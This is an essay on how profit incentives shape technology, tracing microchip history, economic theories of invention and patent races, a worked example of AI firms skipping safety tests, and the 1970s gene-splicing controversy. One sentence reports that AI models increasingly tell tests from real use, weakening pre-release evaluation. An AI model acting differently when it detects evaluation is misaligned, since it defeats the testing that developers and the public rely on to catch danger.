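# How business incentives drive technology, and what that means for governing AI carefully

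## What it takes to turn an idea into a technology in use

Technological innovation is the process that turns a research result into something people use. The discovery often costs less than the work that follows. Someone has to pay for staff and equipment before there is anything to sell, find buyers for an early version that is usually expensive and often faulty, and keep improving it until a wider public wants it. In market economies, private firms do most of this work and expect to profit from it, so what investors and customers will pay for strongly influences what firms build, how fast they build it and how much care they take.

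That last effect has drawn the most attention in artificial intelligence (AI). A few frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, largely decide for themselves when those models are ready for release. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that began with a 2023 summit of governments, put the cost of developing one of these models at hundreds of millions of dollars. It projected that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion by 2027 if the trend held. Little of the underlying economics is unique to AI, though, and the microchip went through all the same stages two generations ago.

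### From the transistor to the microchip

A transistor is a tiny electronic switch. A microchip, or integrated circuit, is a set of transistors and their wiring on a single piece of material, usually silicon. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain built the first transistor in 1947 at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T. In *Anteing Up*, a study of the government's role in the chip industry, Slomovic (1988) notes that Bell's research director had seen before World War II that mechanical switches could not handle the growth in telephone traffic, and that the Bell System was a big enough customer to justify the research on its own.

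Getting from there to a product that others would buy took longer. According to History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, a silicon transistor from the electronics firm Texas Instruments sold for $23.95 in 1954, when one made of germanium, an older material, cost $3.56. The firm did not reach its target price of $2.50 until 1963. Bell Labs had a policy of sharing what it knew about transistors, and some of its people left because they saw a chance to profit from the device. One was William Shockley, who had worked on the invention and set up a company in California to make a cheap silicon transistor. He then switched to a more obscure device and managed his staff badly, and in 1957 eight of them decided to leave.

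The founders of Fairchild Semiconductor had skills but no money. Gordon Moore recalled in *The Accidental Entrepreneur* that two bankers approached some 30 companies for the group and that all of them refused without a meeting. Then the bankers ran into Sherman Fairchild, a technology enthusiast, whose camera company put up about $1.3 million. Each founder added $500, a month's salary at the time. The money paid for furnaces and laboratories before the firm had anything to sell.

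Staff wanted a share of the gain too. The founders hired an experienced general manager, Ed Baldwin, and offered him the same stake they had, but he never paid his $500, so he never got the stock. In 1959 he left with several colleagues and the company's book of manufacturing recipes to start a competitor nearby. Moore counted dozens of companies that came out of Fairchild. He and another founder, Robert Noyce, eventually left to start Intel.

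Fairchild's first customer was IBM, which ordered 100 transistors at $150 each in early 1958 for a bomber's onboard computer. Fairchild did not yet have a prototype, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Silicon Dioxide Solution*, but it delivered the transistors that July. By the end of the year customers were reporting unstable transistors, and one had stopped working altogether. A technician traced the failures to specks of dust and solder inside the metal cans, and workers began tapping each can with a pencil eraser to see whether anything came loose. The Computer History Museum's industry timeline entry *1958* describes the fault as a threat to the firm's survival.

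A year earlier, in December 1957, Jean Hoerni, another founder, had described a better design in his notebook. It left a layer of silicon dioxide over the transistor's sensitive parts, where other makers etched it away. The Computer History Museum's *1959* attributes the delay in developing it to the company's focus on getting its first devices into production. Moore says the design needed four precisely aligned masking steps, which nobody at the firm could yet do. The two explanations are hard to separate, since a firm under less pressure to ship might have worked on the alignment sooner. Hoerni returned to the idea after the failures, and Fairchild sold its first "planar" transistor in April 1960. Aircraft electronics makers soon demanded it, and the contractor for the Minuteman missile's guidance system insisted on it.

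So commercial pressure probably helped to keep the more reliable transistor out of use at first, but the same pressure later made it the standard. It helped that the buyers themselves suffered from the faults. They noticed, complained and could buy elsewhere.

Hoerni's oxide layer also made the microchip practical, because Noyce realised that metal wiring could run along the top of it. Fairchild put its first chips on sale in March 1961. They cost many times as much as the transistors they replaced, and the Computer History Museum's *1962* lists military and space systems among the few uses where small size and low power outweighed the price. Texas Instruments had charged $1,000 each for 64 handmade circuits. *Silicon Chips Take Man to the Moon* (Laws, 2019) reports that Fairchild charged $43.50 each for a trial batch of 100 in 1962. Fairchild then supplied most of the nearly 200,000 chips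 for the first version of the Apollo spacecraft's computer, at an average of $20 to $30 each. The project used 60 percent of American chip output in 1963. The federal government bought every chip sold in 1962, when the market was worth $4 million, and 37 percent of those sold in 1968, when it was worth $312 million.

Slomovic finds that government research contracts produced almost none of the main inventions, but government orders gave firms a reason to invest, cash while they worked, and detailed reports from users on what was going wrong. She considers whether the industry would have arisen a few years later without those orders, and concludes that capabilities and uses drove each other too closely for anyone to say.

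### Who keeps the gain and who bears the harm

Economists use the term *appropriability* for the share of an innovation's value that the innovator can keep as profit. This share was very low for one of Intel's early processes, which worked so well that competitors quickly copied it. Another process was hard enough to master that Intel had it to itself for seven years. The share is usually low, and the economist William Nordhaus later estimated it across American business.

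Much of the rest is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. A good externality arises when one chipmaker's discovery on the factory floor lowers a competitor's costs. Bengio and colleagues describe a bad one, in which someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The victim bears the harm, and the developer's costs do not include it.

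*Learning by doing* is the fall in cost or rise in quality that comes from making and selling a product, as when customers' reports of failing transistors led Fairchild to discover the dust in its cans. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, found learning rates that averaged 20 percent across seven generations of memory chips, meaning that each doubling of total output cuts the cost by a fifth. Ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, would cut the cost to about 11 percent of its starting level. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, found a rate of around 22 percent in more recent data. Irwin and Klenow also found that a firm learns three times as much from an extra unit of its own output as from a rival's. The firm that sells the most therefore improves fastest, though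 its rivals also gain some of the knowledge.

This is one source of *first-mover advantage*, the extra profit or market share that goes to the first company to enter a market. Texas Instruments was the only producer of silicon transistors for three years and became the largest independent supplier in the industry. The advantage can also vanish when competitors enter and drive down the price. Slomovic describes chips that were no longer worth making for the pioneer after this happened.

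The last of these terms is the *race to the bottom*, in which each firm takes less care because its rivals might, so all of them take less care than they would jointly choose. Two AI developers are in such a race if each skips a month of testing because it expects the other to skip it, though both would have preferred to do the testing.

### What careful governance means

Careful governance of a technology has four parts. The developer tests the product before release. Somebody has the power to delay or stop it, even if that means losing sales. People outside the company who have no stake in the launch check the work. Some of the rules are binding, so the company cannot drop them when they become inconvenient. NASA came close to having all four with its chip suppliers. It required rigorous tests of the chips and inspections of the factories, and as the buyer it could refuse chips it did not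 trust.

The public has much less control over AI. Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable because models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, and some of these plans commit the company to withholding a model or halting its development beyond a certain level of danger. Most such commitments are voluntary, and companies can change them. Outside assessments of whether companies keep them are scarce, and there is no standard audit. Some governments, notably the European Union and California, have begun to introduce binding laws, but as of February 2026 these were too recent for anyone to judge their effect.

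### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm has an AI model ready to sell. Three more months of testing would cost the firm $300 million in lost sales and running costs, and would cut the chance of an accident that does $100 billion of damage from 2 percent to 1 percent.

The firm can lose at most $20 billion, because that is all it is worth, and beyond that point it is bankrupt and others bear the damage. To the firm, then, one percentage point less risk is worth 1 percent of $20 billion, or $200 million. That is less than the $300 million the tests cost, so it releases now. To society the same reduction is worth 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Society would wait, and would come out $700 million ahead. (This leaves out what users lose by getting the model three months late. If that came to more than $700 million, releasing now would be right for society too.)

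Now suppose the firm has a rival with a similar model. If the firm waits, there is an even chance that the rival releases first, which would cost the firm $800 million in lost customers. This adds $400 million to the expected cost of waiting, so the firm's expected net loss from testing rises from $100 million to $500 million. The calculation for society hardly changes, because most of the $800 million would move from one company to the other.

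| Who decides | Cost of waiting | Expected damage avoided | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that can lose $20 billion, no rival | $300 million | $200 million | Release |
| Same firm, with a rival | $700 million | $200 million | Release |
| Firm that can lose $40 billion, no rival | $300 million | $400 million | Wait |
| Same firm, with a rival | $700 million | $400 million | Release |
| Society | $300 million | $1 billion | Wait |

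The $20 billion firm skips the tests even without a rival because of the externality, and competition makes that problem worse. The $40 billion firm skips them only because it has a rival. Two $40 billion firms are in a true race to the bottom because each would be $100 million better off if both waited, but neither will wait alone. They should welcome a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competing company at once, because it would remove their fear of coming second. Two $20 billion firms would each lose $100 million under the same rule, so they have a reason to lobby against it, however much the public gains.

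Real companies differ from these in ways that can either strengthen or weaken the incentive to invest in safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first in the series, notes that a risky release can damage a company's reputation, which gives it more to lose. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer whose business customers pay when a model misbehaves. Those customers will pay more for a safer model, so safety earns revenue, and competition among them generally increases the developer's investment in it. This is the same kind of demand as the Minuteman contractor's. But the competition in that result is between the developer's customers, and the price would still not reflect harm to people who never bought anything. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that many AI developers are start-ups running at enormous losses, so fear of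 going under adds to the pressure of the race and further reduces the care they take to prevent rare disasters. Nobody has settled which effect is larger. The *International AI Safety Report* found no direct studies of safety spending in the AI market and had to argue from theory and from other industries.

Weakening the profit motive can reduce innovation. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, argue that firms usually innovate too little already, because inventors capture so little of the value they create, and that strict liability for harm would make this worse. Yet they also accept that firms will race regardless of the risk if they profit from arriving first and do not pay for the damage. Early rules can also lock in a worse design. By 1962 American regulators were accepting applications only for "proven" types of nuclear reactor,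 and the world ended up with light water reactors, which experts even then did not consider the most promising for efficiency or safety. It remains unclear which incentives can be changed to make firms more careful without also losing the technology they produce.

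## How economists came to explain invention by profit, 1911 to 2004

Nineteenth-century economists mostly treated new technology as something that came from outside the economy. The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter made it central to his theory. In *The Theory of Economic Development* (1911) he distinguished the inventor, who has an idea, from the entrepreneur, who puts it to use, for example by selling a new product or making an old one in a new way. The entrepreneur usually has no capital and must borrow it. If the venture works, it earns more than an ordinary return until imitators arrive and prices fall. Economists still call this temporary excess *Schumpeterian profit*. The founders of Fairchild Semiconductor fit this description well, and competitors set up near them.

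By 1942, when Schumpeter published *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*, many large corporations had their own laboratories, and he had come to see the large firm as the main source of progress. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, quotes his remark that the trail of progress leads "to the doors of the large concerns". A large firm can spread the cost of research over more sales, and it can hold off imitators for long enough to earn the money back. Schumpeter accepted that such a firm wastes some of the economy's potential at any given moment, but he thought faster progress might require this. He also expected a later innovation to destroy the firm's power, a process he called creative destruction. Shapiro thinks one part of the argument is weaker now, because small firms, which Schumpeter believed would struggle to pay for research, can raise money from outside investors much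 more easily.

None of this explains why inventors work on one problem and not another. Jacob Schmookler (1966), in *Invention and Economic Growth*, studied this question using American patent records. In railroads, patents rose and fell with investment in the industry, and usually lagged behind it. If inventions had driven the investment, the patents should have come first. Horseshoes are a simpler example of invention following demand. Inventors kept improving them while people depended on horses, and lost interest once engines replaced the horses.

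The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1974 that demand cannot explain when an invention arrives. People had wanted cures for infections for centuries, but doctors could do little until scientists understood bacteria. Patent counts are also a crude measure, because a minor gadget counts as much as the transistor. Schmookler's evidence supports the narrower claim that demand influences which inventions people pursue among those science has already made possible.

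### Why markets pay for too little research

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that profit does not guide invention well, because an invention is information and markets handle information badly.

One difficulty is that nobody can predict what a research project will produce, and most people dislike gambling with their savings. In an ideal market they could insure against every bad outcome, but an inventor insured against failure would have less reason to succeed, just as an owner with a generous fire policy has less reason to prevent fires. A corporation can act as its own insurer by running many small projects, though Arrow considered this an imperfect solution.

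Selling the result is harder still. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to pay. Passing it on costs almost nothing, so society does best if everyone can use it free of charge, but then the inventor earns nothing. Patents are a compromise that gives the inventor some income, though only part of the idea's value, by keeping other people from using the idea as widely as they should. Arrow imagined a researcher who discovers, after elaborate tests, that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the researcher charge manufacturers who use the metal for that purpose, but could hardly let the researcher charge another inventor who learns of the result and starts testing related metals. Employees also take what they know to their next job, as Fairchild found when its general manager left.

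The problem is worst for basic research, whose results are useful mainly for doing more research. Arrow concluded that getting enough invention would require funding from the government or another body that does not have to make a profit. He noted that universities, governments and private individuals were already doing most basic research.

### Public money and venture capital

The American government had become the largest of these funders through war. During World War II the engineer Vannevar Bush ran a federal office that paid universities and companies to work on radar, penicillin and much else. *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), his report to the president, urged the government to keep funding research in peacetime. The Cold War gave the government a reason to do so, and by the mid-1960s it was paying for about two thirds of all American research and development. In 1958, after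 the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA paid for much of early computer science, including university laboratories for AI, and for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew.

Public funding also creates bad incentives. In a comment published with Arrow's paper, Charles Hitch described how the Army Air Corps had bought aircraft before World War II. Companies built prototypes at their own expense, test pilots flew them, and the best one won a production contract. By 1962 a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, more than any aircraft company could risk. So the Air Force chose a company based on drawings and paid that company's costs plus a fee. Companies now had a reason to promise too much, they lost nothing if they were wrong, and competition ended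 once the Air Force chose a winner. Hitch thought the waste was serious but had no practical alternative to offer.

The economist Mariana Mazzucato gave the state much more credit in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). Her best-known example is the iPhone, which uses the internet, satellite positioning, a touchscreen and the Siri voice assistant. Public money, much of it military, supported the early work behind all four when private investors thought the risk too high or the payoff too distant. She argued that private shareholders took the reward for risks the public had carried, and proposed that governments keep a stake in what they fund.

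Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi attacked this account in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020). They objected that anyone can trace a successful product back to some public grant. The officials who paid for the ARPANET were not trying to build a phone, and nobody knows what private firms would have developed without them. Governments also back failures, such as the solar company Solyndra, which went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million. Mazzucato answers that every investor in new technology has failures, and that the government also lent $465 million to Tesla and took no share of the gain when Tesla succeeded.

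Arrow's argument explains much of this dispute. Firms have the least reason to pay for early research, where Mazzucato's evidence is strongest, and the most reason to pay for turning it into a product, the work her critics say she undervalues. Chips fall in between. Government orders for them mattered a great deal, but government research contracts mattered very little.

Private investors eventually found a way to back risky young firms. Venture capital funds buy shares in many of them, expecting most to fail and a few to earn enough to cover the losses. It is hard to tell how much innovation this causes, because investors are drawn to fields that are already promising. Samuel Kortum and Josh Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, addressed this problem by using a change in American rules. In 1979 the government clarified that pension funds could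 invest in venture capital, so investment rose for a reason unrelated to any new technology. They estimated that, across 20 manufacturing industries, a dollar of venture capital produced about three times as many patents as a dollar of corporate research. Venture capital equaled less than 3 percent of corporate research spending from 1983 to 1992, but may have accounted for 8 percent of industrial innovation.

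Kortum and Lerner tested whether start-ups were patenting more of what they invented just to impress investors. Using firms from one county in Massachusetts, they found that other inventors cited the patents of venture-backed firms more often, which suggests that those firms were not just patenting more minor inventions.

### Who has the most to gain from a new product

Schumpeter had argued that large, established firms were the best innovators. Arrow showed why a firm with a secure monopoly might be a poor one. Suppose the monopolist earns 60 a year from its product and could earn 100 from a new product that makes the old one worthless. It would gain only 40 by switching, while a newcomer with no existing product would gain the full 100. If developing the new product costs the equivalent of 70 a year, only the newcomer would profit from doing so. Economists call the monopolist's weaker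 incentive the *replacement effect*.

Arrow's own model dealt with inventions that cut the cost of making an existing product. Suppose customers buy 40 units at a price of $60 and one more unit for each dollar off the price, and an invention cuts the cost per unit from $60 to $50. In a competitive industry the price is already $60, so an outside inventor can charge producers a royalty of $10 a unit and collect $400. A monopolist would have charged $80 before the invention, sold 20 units and earned $400. Afterwards it would charge $75, sell 25 units and earn $625, a gain of $225, which is little more than half of what the outside inventor gets. Society could gain $450 if firms sold the product at its new cost, so even the outside inventor has slightly too little incentive to invent.

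Arrow assumed that nobody else could invent anything in the monopolist's market. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery dropped that assumption in 1982. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the debate, explains their model as an auction in which the firm that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent. In the earlier example, the monopolist earns 60 from the old product, and we now assume that this product would keep some customers after the new one appeared. If the monopolist wins the patent, it earns 100. If the newcomer wins, the two compete, and the newcomer earns 50 while the old monopolist earns 20. Winning is therefore worth 80 to the monopolist and at most 50 to the newcomer. The monopolist will outbid the newcomer because a monopoly earns more than two competitors combined.

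| Situation | What the monopolist gains by inventing | What the newcomer gains by inventing |
|---|---|---|
| No threat from the newcomer, old product becomes worthless | 100 − 60 = 40 | 100 |
| Newcomer will invent if the monopolist does not, old product still sells | 100 − 20 = 80 | 50 |
| Newcomer will invent if the monopolist does not, old product becomes worthless | 100 − 0 = 100 | 100 |

Research is rarely as predictable as an auction. Jennifer Reinganum replied in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983) that when success is uncertain, the monopolist may well keep earning its old profits for some time, which weakens its incentive to replace them. Under this uncertainty, it invests less than the newcomer if the new product would make the old one worthless. But Gilbert notes that the result can reverse when the old product remains a close substitute, and in some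 numerical examples the monopolist invests more than twice as much as the newcomer.

Salant (1982) raised another objection in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. The result depends on nobody being able to sell a patent. If patents can be sold, the firm that is better at research wins the race. In the example, the newcomer could invent the product and sell the patent to the monopolist for anything between 50 and 80, and both would be better off. Large technology companies make much the same bargain when they buy promising start-ups.

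So an established firm's caution may depend on how much competition it expects. It has good reason to keep a new product in the laboratory while no one else can launch one, which may partly explain why Google, with a search business to protect, was slow to release a chatbot. Once a rival appears, the established firm can have more reason to hurry than the rival does.

The evidence does not settle the argument between Schumpeter and Arrow. In the studies Gilbert reviewed, large firms had a modest advantage in improving production processes, because they can apply each improvement to more output. For new products, he found little evidence that monopoly helps and some evidence that competition does. Shapiro thinks the two views are compatible, because a firm innovates when it can win or protect profitable sales by offering something better and imitators will not take the profit away at once.

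### Patent races

When several firms are after the same invention, each has to consider what the others will spend. In the simplest model, *N* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V*, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A firm that spends *x* while its rivals together spend *R* can expect to make

*V* × *x* / (*x* + *R*) − *x*.

A firm keeps spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *V* × *R* / (*x* + *R*)² = 1. Since the firms are equal, *R* is (*N* − 1) × *x*. Each firm therefore spends *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*², and together they spend *V*(*N* − 1)/*N*.

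If the prize is worth 100, two firms spend 25 each, or 50 in total, and each expects a profit of 25. Five firms spend 16 each, or 80 in total, and each expects a profit of 4. Ten firms spend 9 each, or 90 in total, and each expects a profit of 1. As more firms compete, each spends less, but their total spending rises toward the value of the prize.

In this contest the extra spending does not benefit society, because somebody would win the same prize without it. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, made the model more realistic by adding time. Each firm pays for a research programme that has some chance of success at every moment, and the first to succeed takes the prize. More firms now make the invention arrive sooner, even though each spends less. Loury still found two kinds of waste. Each firm spends more than would be best for all of them together, because it ignores that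 improving its own chances worsens everyone else's. Too many firms also enter, because newcomers keep joining as long as they expect any profit.

In 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz published models of the same problem, showing that the outcome depends heavily on how predictable research is. If the firm that spends more is sure to win, a small lead can make the others give up, and the leader can then behave almost like a monopolist. In Loury's model, no firm can gain such a lead because, as Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues explain in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), a firm's past research has no effect on its present chances. All the firms therefore compete hard until one succeeds.

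Real research usually lies between these extremes, because experience helps but does not guarantee success. Gilbert compares a firm with a safe lead to the leading boat in a sailing race, which needs only to stop the others from getting past. In several of these models, firms compete hardest when they are level. In later simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, however, a firm that has fallen behind may spend more than the leader to catch up, while the leader eases off and relies on what it already knows. A large lead can therefore give a company time to be careful, but the company cannot count on keeping it.

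Ending a race also has drawbacks. In 2004 American regulators declined to challenge the merger of Genzyme and Novazyme, the only two companies developing an enzyme treatment for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder. The merger may have avoided some duplicate work, but Shapiro argues that the regulators should have presumed it would slow the research unless the companies showed otherwise. Some duplication might have been well worth the money if it got a treatment to patients sooner.

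In these models, firms compete only on speed. They choose how much to spend on being first but cannot choose to spend less on safety, an option that later models of AI races added.

### How much innovators keep

Arrow had argued that inventors capture only part of the value of what they create, but he did not estimate the share. Nordhaus (2004), in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, estimated it for American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profit margins widened only a little when productivity grew quickly, whereas they should have widened noticeably if firms kept most of the gains from new technology. Eight versions of the calculation suggested that innovators keep between 5.9 and 10.4 percent of the gain in the first year, and Nordhaus settled on 7 percent. He then assumed that imitation and expiring patents reduce this share by 20 percent a year, a rate he took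 from research on how long firms renew their patents.

If an innovation saves the economy $100 a year forever, the innovator keeps $7 a year at first, about $2.60 after five years and less than $1 after ten. Everyone else gets the rest. To add up sums from different years, economists discount the later ones, because money is worth more now than later. At Nordhaus's discount rate of 10 percent a year, the total savings are worth $100 / 0.10, or $1,000 today. The innovator's part also shrinks by 20 percent a year, so it is worth $7 / (0.10 + 0.20), or about $23, which is 2.3 percent of the total.

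When Nordhaus also allowed for economic growth of 3 percent a year, he got 2.2 percent. He did not give the formula for this step. Adding growth to the calculation above in the most obvious way gives $26 out of $1,429, or 1.8 percent. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in his inputs, which by his own account could put the figure between 1.3 and 3.3 percent.

This number covers only profit above a normal return, so innovators also get back the cost of their research and a fair reward for the risk. It is also an average. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study, contrasts weather forecasting, where the knowledge is public and nobody can keep the gain, with patented drugs, where producers may keep a large part of it. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, blamed the 1990s bubble in technology shares on investors' belief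 that the companies would keep far more of the value they created than companies actually do.

The estimate should worry anyone who wants to slow innovation. If innovators keep 2.2 percent of the gain, a delay that costs them a dollar of extra profit costs everyone else about $44. The lost profit that a company complains about is therefore a small fraction of what the public loses.

Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated what a delay in research would cost the whole economy. They imagined that the United States stopped all research and development for one year and then resumed the same projects. The country would save that year's research budget, about 2.7 percent of national output. Every later advance would arrive a year late, so output in each following year would be 1.8 percent lower than otherwise. Discounted at 5 percent a year, these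 losses add up to 0.018 / 0.05, or 36 percent of one year's output, so each dollar saved on research would cost society about $13.

This baseline attributes all growth in income per person to research. Jones and Summers got lower figures when they allowed for slow adoption and for the investment in new equipment that many inventions need. They also gave reasons the baseline might be too low, such as health gains that are hardly counted in national output. They judged the return to be very large either way.

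### The missing victims

These estimates leave out the harm that a new technology does to people who neither make it nor buy it. Arrow compared an inventor's profit with the benefit to producers and consumers, and in his model the benefit was always at least as large as the profit. Nordhaus measured productivity. Jones and Summers considered some ways innovation can be wasteful, such as when firms duplicate research or take each other's customers, but they did not consider harm to bystanders.

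Including such harm can reverse some of the conclusions. A monopolist's reluctance to replace its product looks like waste in Arrow's model, but it would be useful if the new product were dangerous and the delay gave someone time to find out. On Jones and Summers's figures, a year without any research would make sense only if it prevented harm worth about a third of a year's national output. That is far more harm than ordinary accidents cause, though a catastrophe might cause that much. Delaying a single technology would cost much less, so it would need to prevent much less harm to be worthwhile.

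Making innovators pay for the harm they cause is not enough either. Suppose a product is worth $1 billion to society before counting the harm, and its maker keeps 2.2 percent of that, or $22 million. If the expected harm to bystanders is $50 million, society is still $950 million better off with the product. But a firm that had to pay for all the harm would drop the product, because it would lose $28 million. This is why Bryan and Teodoridis worry about strict liability. A firm that had to pay for none of the harm would launch the product even if the expected harm were $2 billion, leaving society $1 billion worse off.

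## Whether a profitable technology can be held back: cases and arguments since 1974

When a technology is profitable but endangers other people, its makers can agree to hold it back, or a government can force them to. Many people doubt that either works for long when enough money is at stake. Two attempts that began in 1974 offer some evidence. Biologists paused experiments with a new way of splicing genes, but within a few years an industry had formed around the technique. Chemists warned that a common refrigerant could destroy the ozone layer, and its largest producer resisted regulation for a decade before starting to support it.

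### How gene splicing became a business

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that carries the joined DNA can make a substance it otherwise couldn't, such as human insulin. By 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, could splice genes in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists feared that someone would accidentally create a gut bacterium that resisted antibiotics, made a toxin or caused cancer.

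Johnson's briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), recounts that scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. In July 1974 the academy's panel, led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking scientists to postpone the experiments that worried it most. These would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that bacteria can copy. Cohen and Boyer signed the letter. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg recalls that the pause dismayed many scientists but that all of them observed it.

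In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the risk. Laboratories would range from P1, for organisms considered harmless, to P4, with airlocks and protective clothing. Researchers would also use strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to people. The organisers kept weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of the research, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines.

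Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the gene cloning technique in November 1974, during the pause that Cohen and Boyer had endorsed. Stanford's lawyer asked their co-authors to give up any claim to be inventors, and two of them, John Morrow and Robert Helling, refused. Morrow asked how anyone could patent work that the NIH had mostly paid for. Berg worried that news of the application would derail the safety discussions, and few of the scientists at Asilomar knew about it. Helling asked Cohen about the application there, but Cohen would not discuss it. Cohen said that he would not profit personally, and later said that Stanford would require companies using the technique to follow the NIH guidelines.

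In April 1976 Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, founded Genentech to make human insulin in bacteria. Howard Goodman, a colleague of Boyer's at UCSF, and Walter Gilbert at Harvard were also trying to copy the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher in Goodman's laboratory copied a rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The group kept working with the copies for about a month after discovering the breach of NIH rules, and eventually destroyed them. An observer in Boyer's laboratory reported that to the young scientists there "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

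Under the guidelines, anyone copying the natural human insulin gene needed a P4 laboratory, which made the work slow and awkward. Boyer did not want to work in one, and Genentech was in a hurry, so the company paid two specialists at a hospital in southern California to build the gene artificially. The rules were strict because natural animal DNA might carry unknown and dangerous genes with it, a risk that an artificial gene avoided. By September 1978 Genentech had bacteria that made human insulin, and the drug company Eli Lilly signed a contract with it. Arthur Riggs, one of the specialists, later said that the controversy had changed the plan.

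### Why Congress never covered industry

The guidelines applied only to research funded by the NIH, and later by any federal agency. Johnson reports that most companies chose to follow them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says instead that federal agencies used their existing powers to make private laboratories comply. Johnson's account seems more likely, because Congress spent several years considering whether to create that kind of power.

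Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff paper by Zimmerman, describes one that would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to all recombinant DNA work, public or private, for two years. Senator Edward Kennedy sponsored a stricter bill. Two bills got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 people at a scientific conference in June 1977 signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Cohen also campaigned against legislation. A much weaker bill in 1980 would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing, and Congress did not act on that either.

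It is hard to tell whether scientists' interests or their beliefs defeated the bills, because both changed at the same time. They had lost some months of work to the pause of 1974, whereas a strict law in 1977 might have cost a few of them a fortune. One UCSF microbiologist complained at the time of "capitalism sticking its nose into the lab". But Genentech was tiny, with $100,000 of venture capital behind its insulin project in mid-1976, and most of the scientists who wrote to Congress probably had no stake in any company. They did have careers that depended on the technique, and many had also come to think that it was safe.

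The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and a colleague proposed making them voluntary. That July the NIH exempted work with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 percent of studies used. In 1982 its advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

The feared harms never appeared. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments with recombinant DNA without one documented hazard to public health. Some of the early restrictions were therefore unnecessary, though nobody could have known that in 1975. Wright (2016), in *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, argues that social interests, including those of governments, ended the dispute before anyone had resolved the technical questions. The argument has some merit.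 By 1978 scientists had learned some reassuring facts, such as that bacteria lack the machinery to use most natural animal genes, but most of the safety record that Berg cites came after the NIH had relaxed the rules.

### The city that regulated companies

Some cities regulated recombinant DNA research when Congress would not. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in 1976, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked what would happen if something from it got into the sewers. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city council halted all recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed a board of residents to study the risk. In 1977 the council banned P4 experiments and required all other recombinant DNA work to follow the NIH guidelines, with some additions. It acted under its public health powers, which applied no matter who funded the research. Baltimore, who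 worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that he could not do experiments in Cambridge that the NIH allowed.

Researchers and companies could avoid such rules by moving. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco because it feared other towns would regulate it. Gilbert, a co-founder of Biogen, did important experiments at a biological warfare laboratory in England because he expected the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to delay him.

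When Biogen wanted an American laboratory in 1980, it chose Cambridge. It needed to be near Harvard and MIT, and its managers reasoned that Cambridge had already had its fight over recombinant DNA, while neighbouring towns might still have theirs to come. The city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, so Biogen helped it write a new one. The company accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to a yearly review of its permit, because the city could then have shut a plant on which Biogen had just spent millions of dollars. The Genetics Institute, a start-up whose founders wanted to stay close to their Harvard laboratories, first planned to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules on recombinant DNA. Two hundred residents came to discuss the plan, and Somerville considered banning the research. The company settled in Cambridge in 1982.

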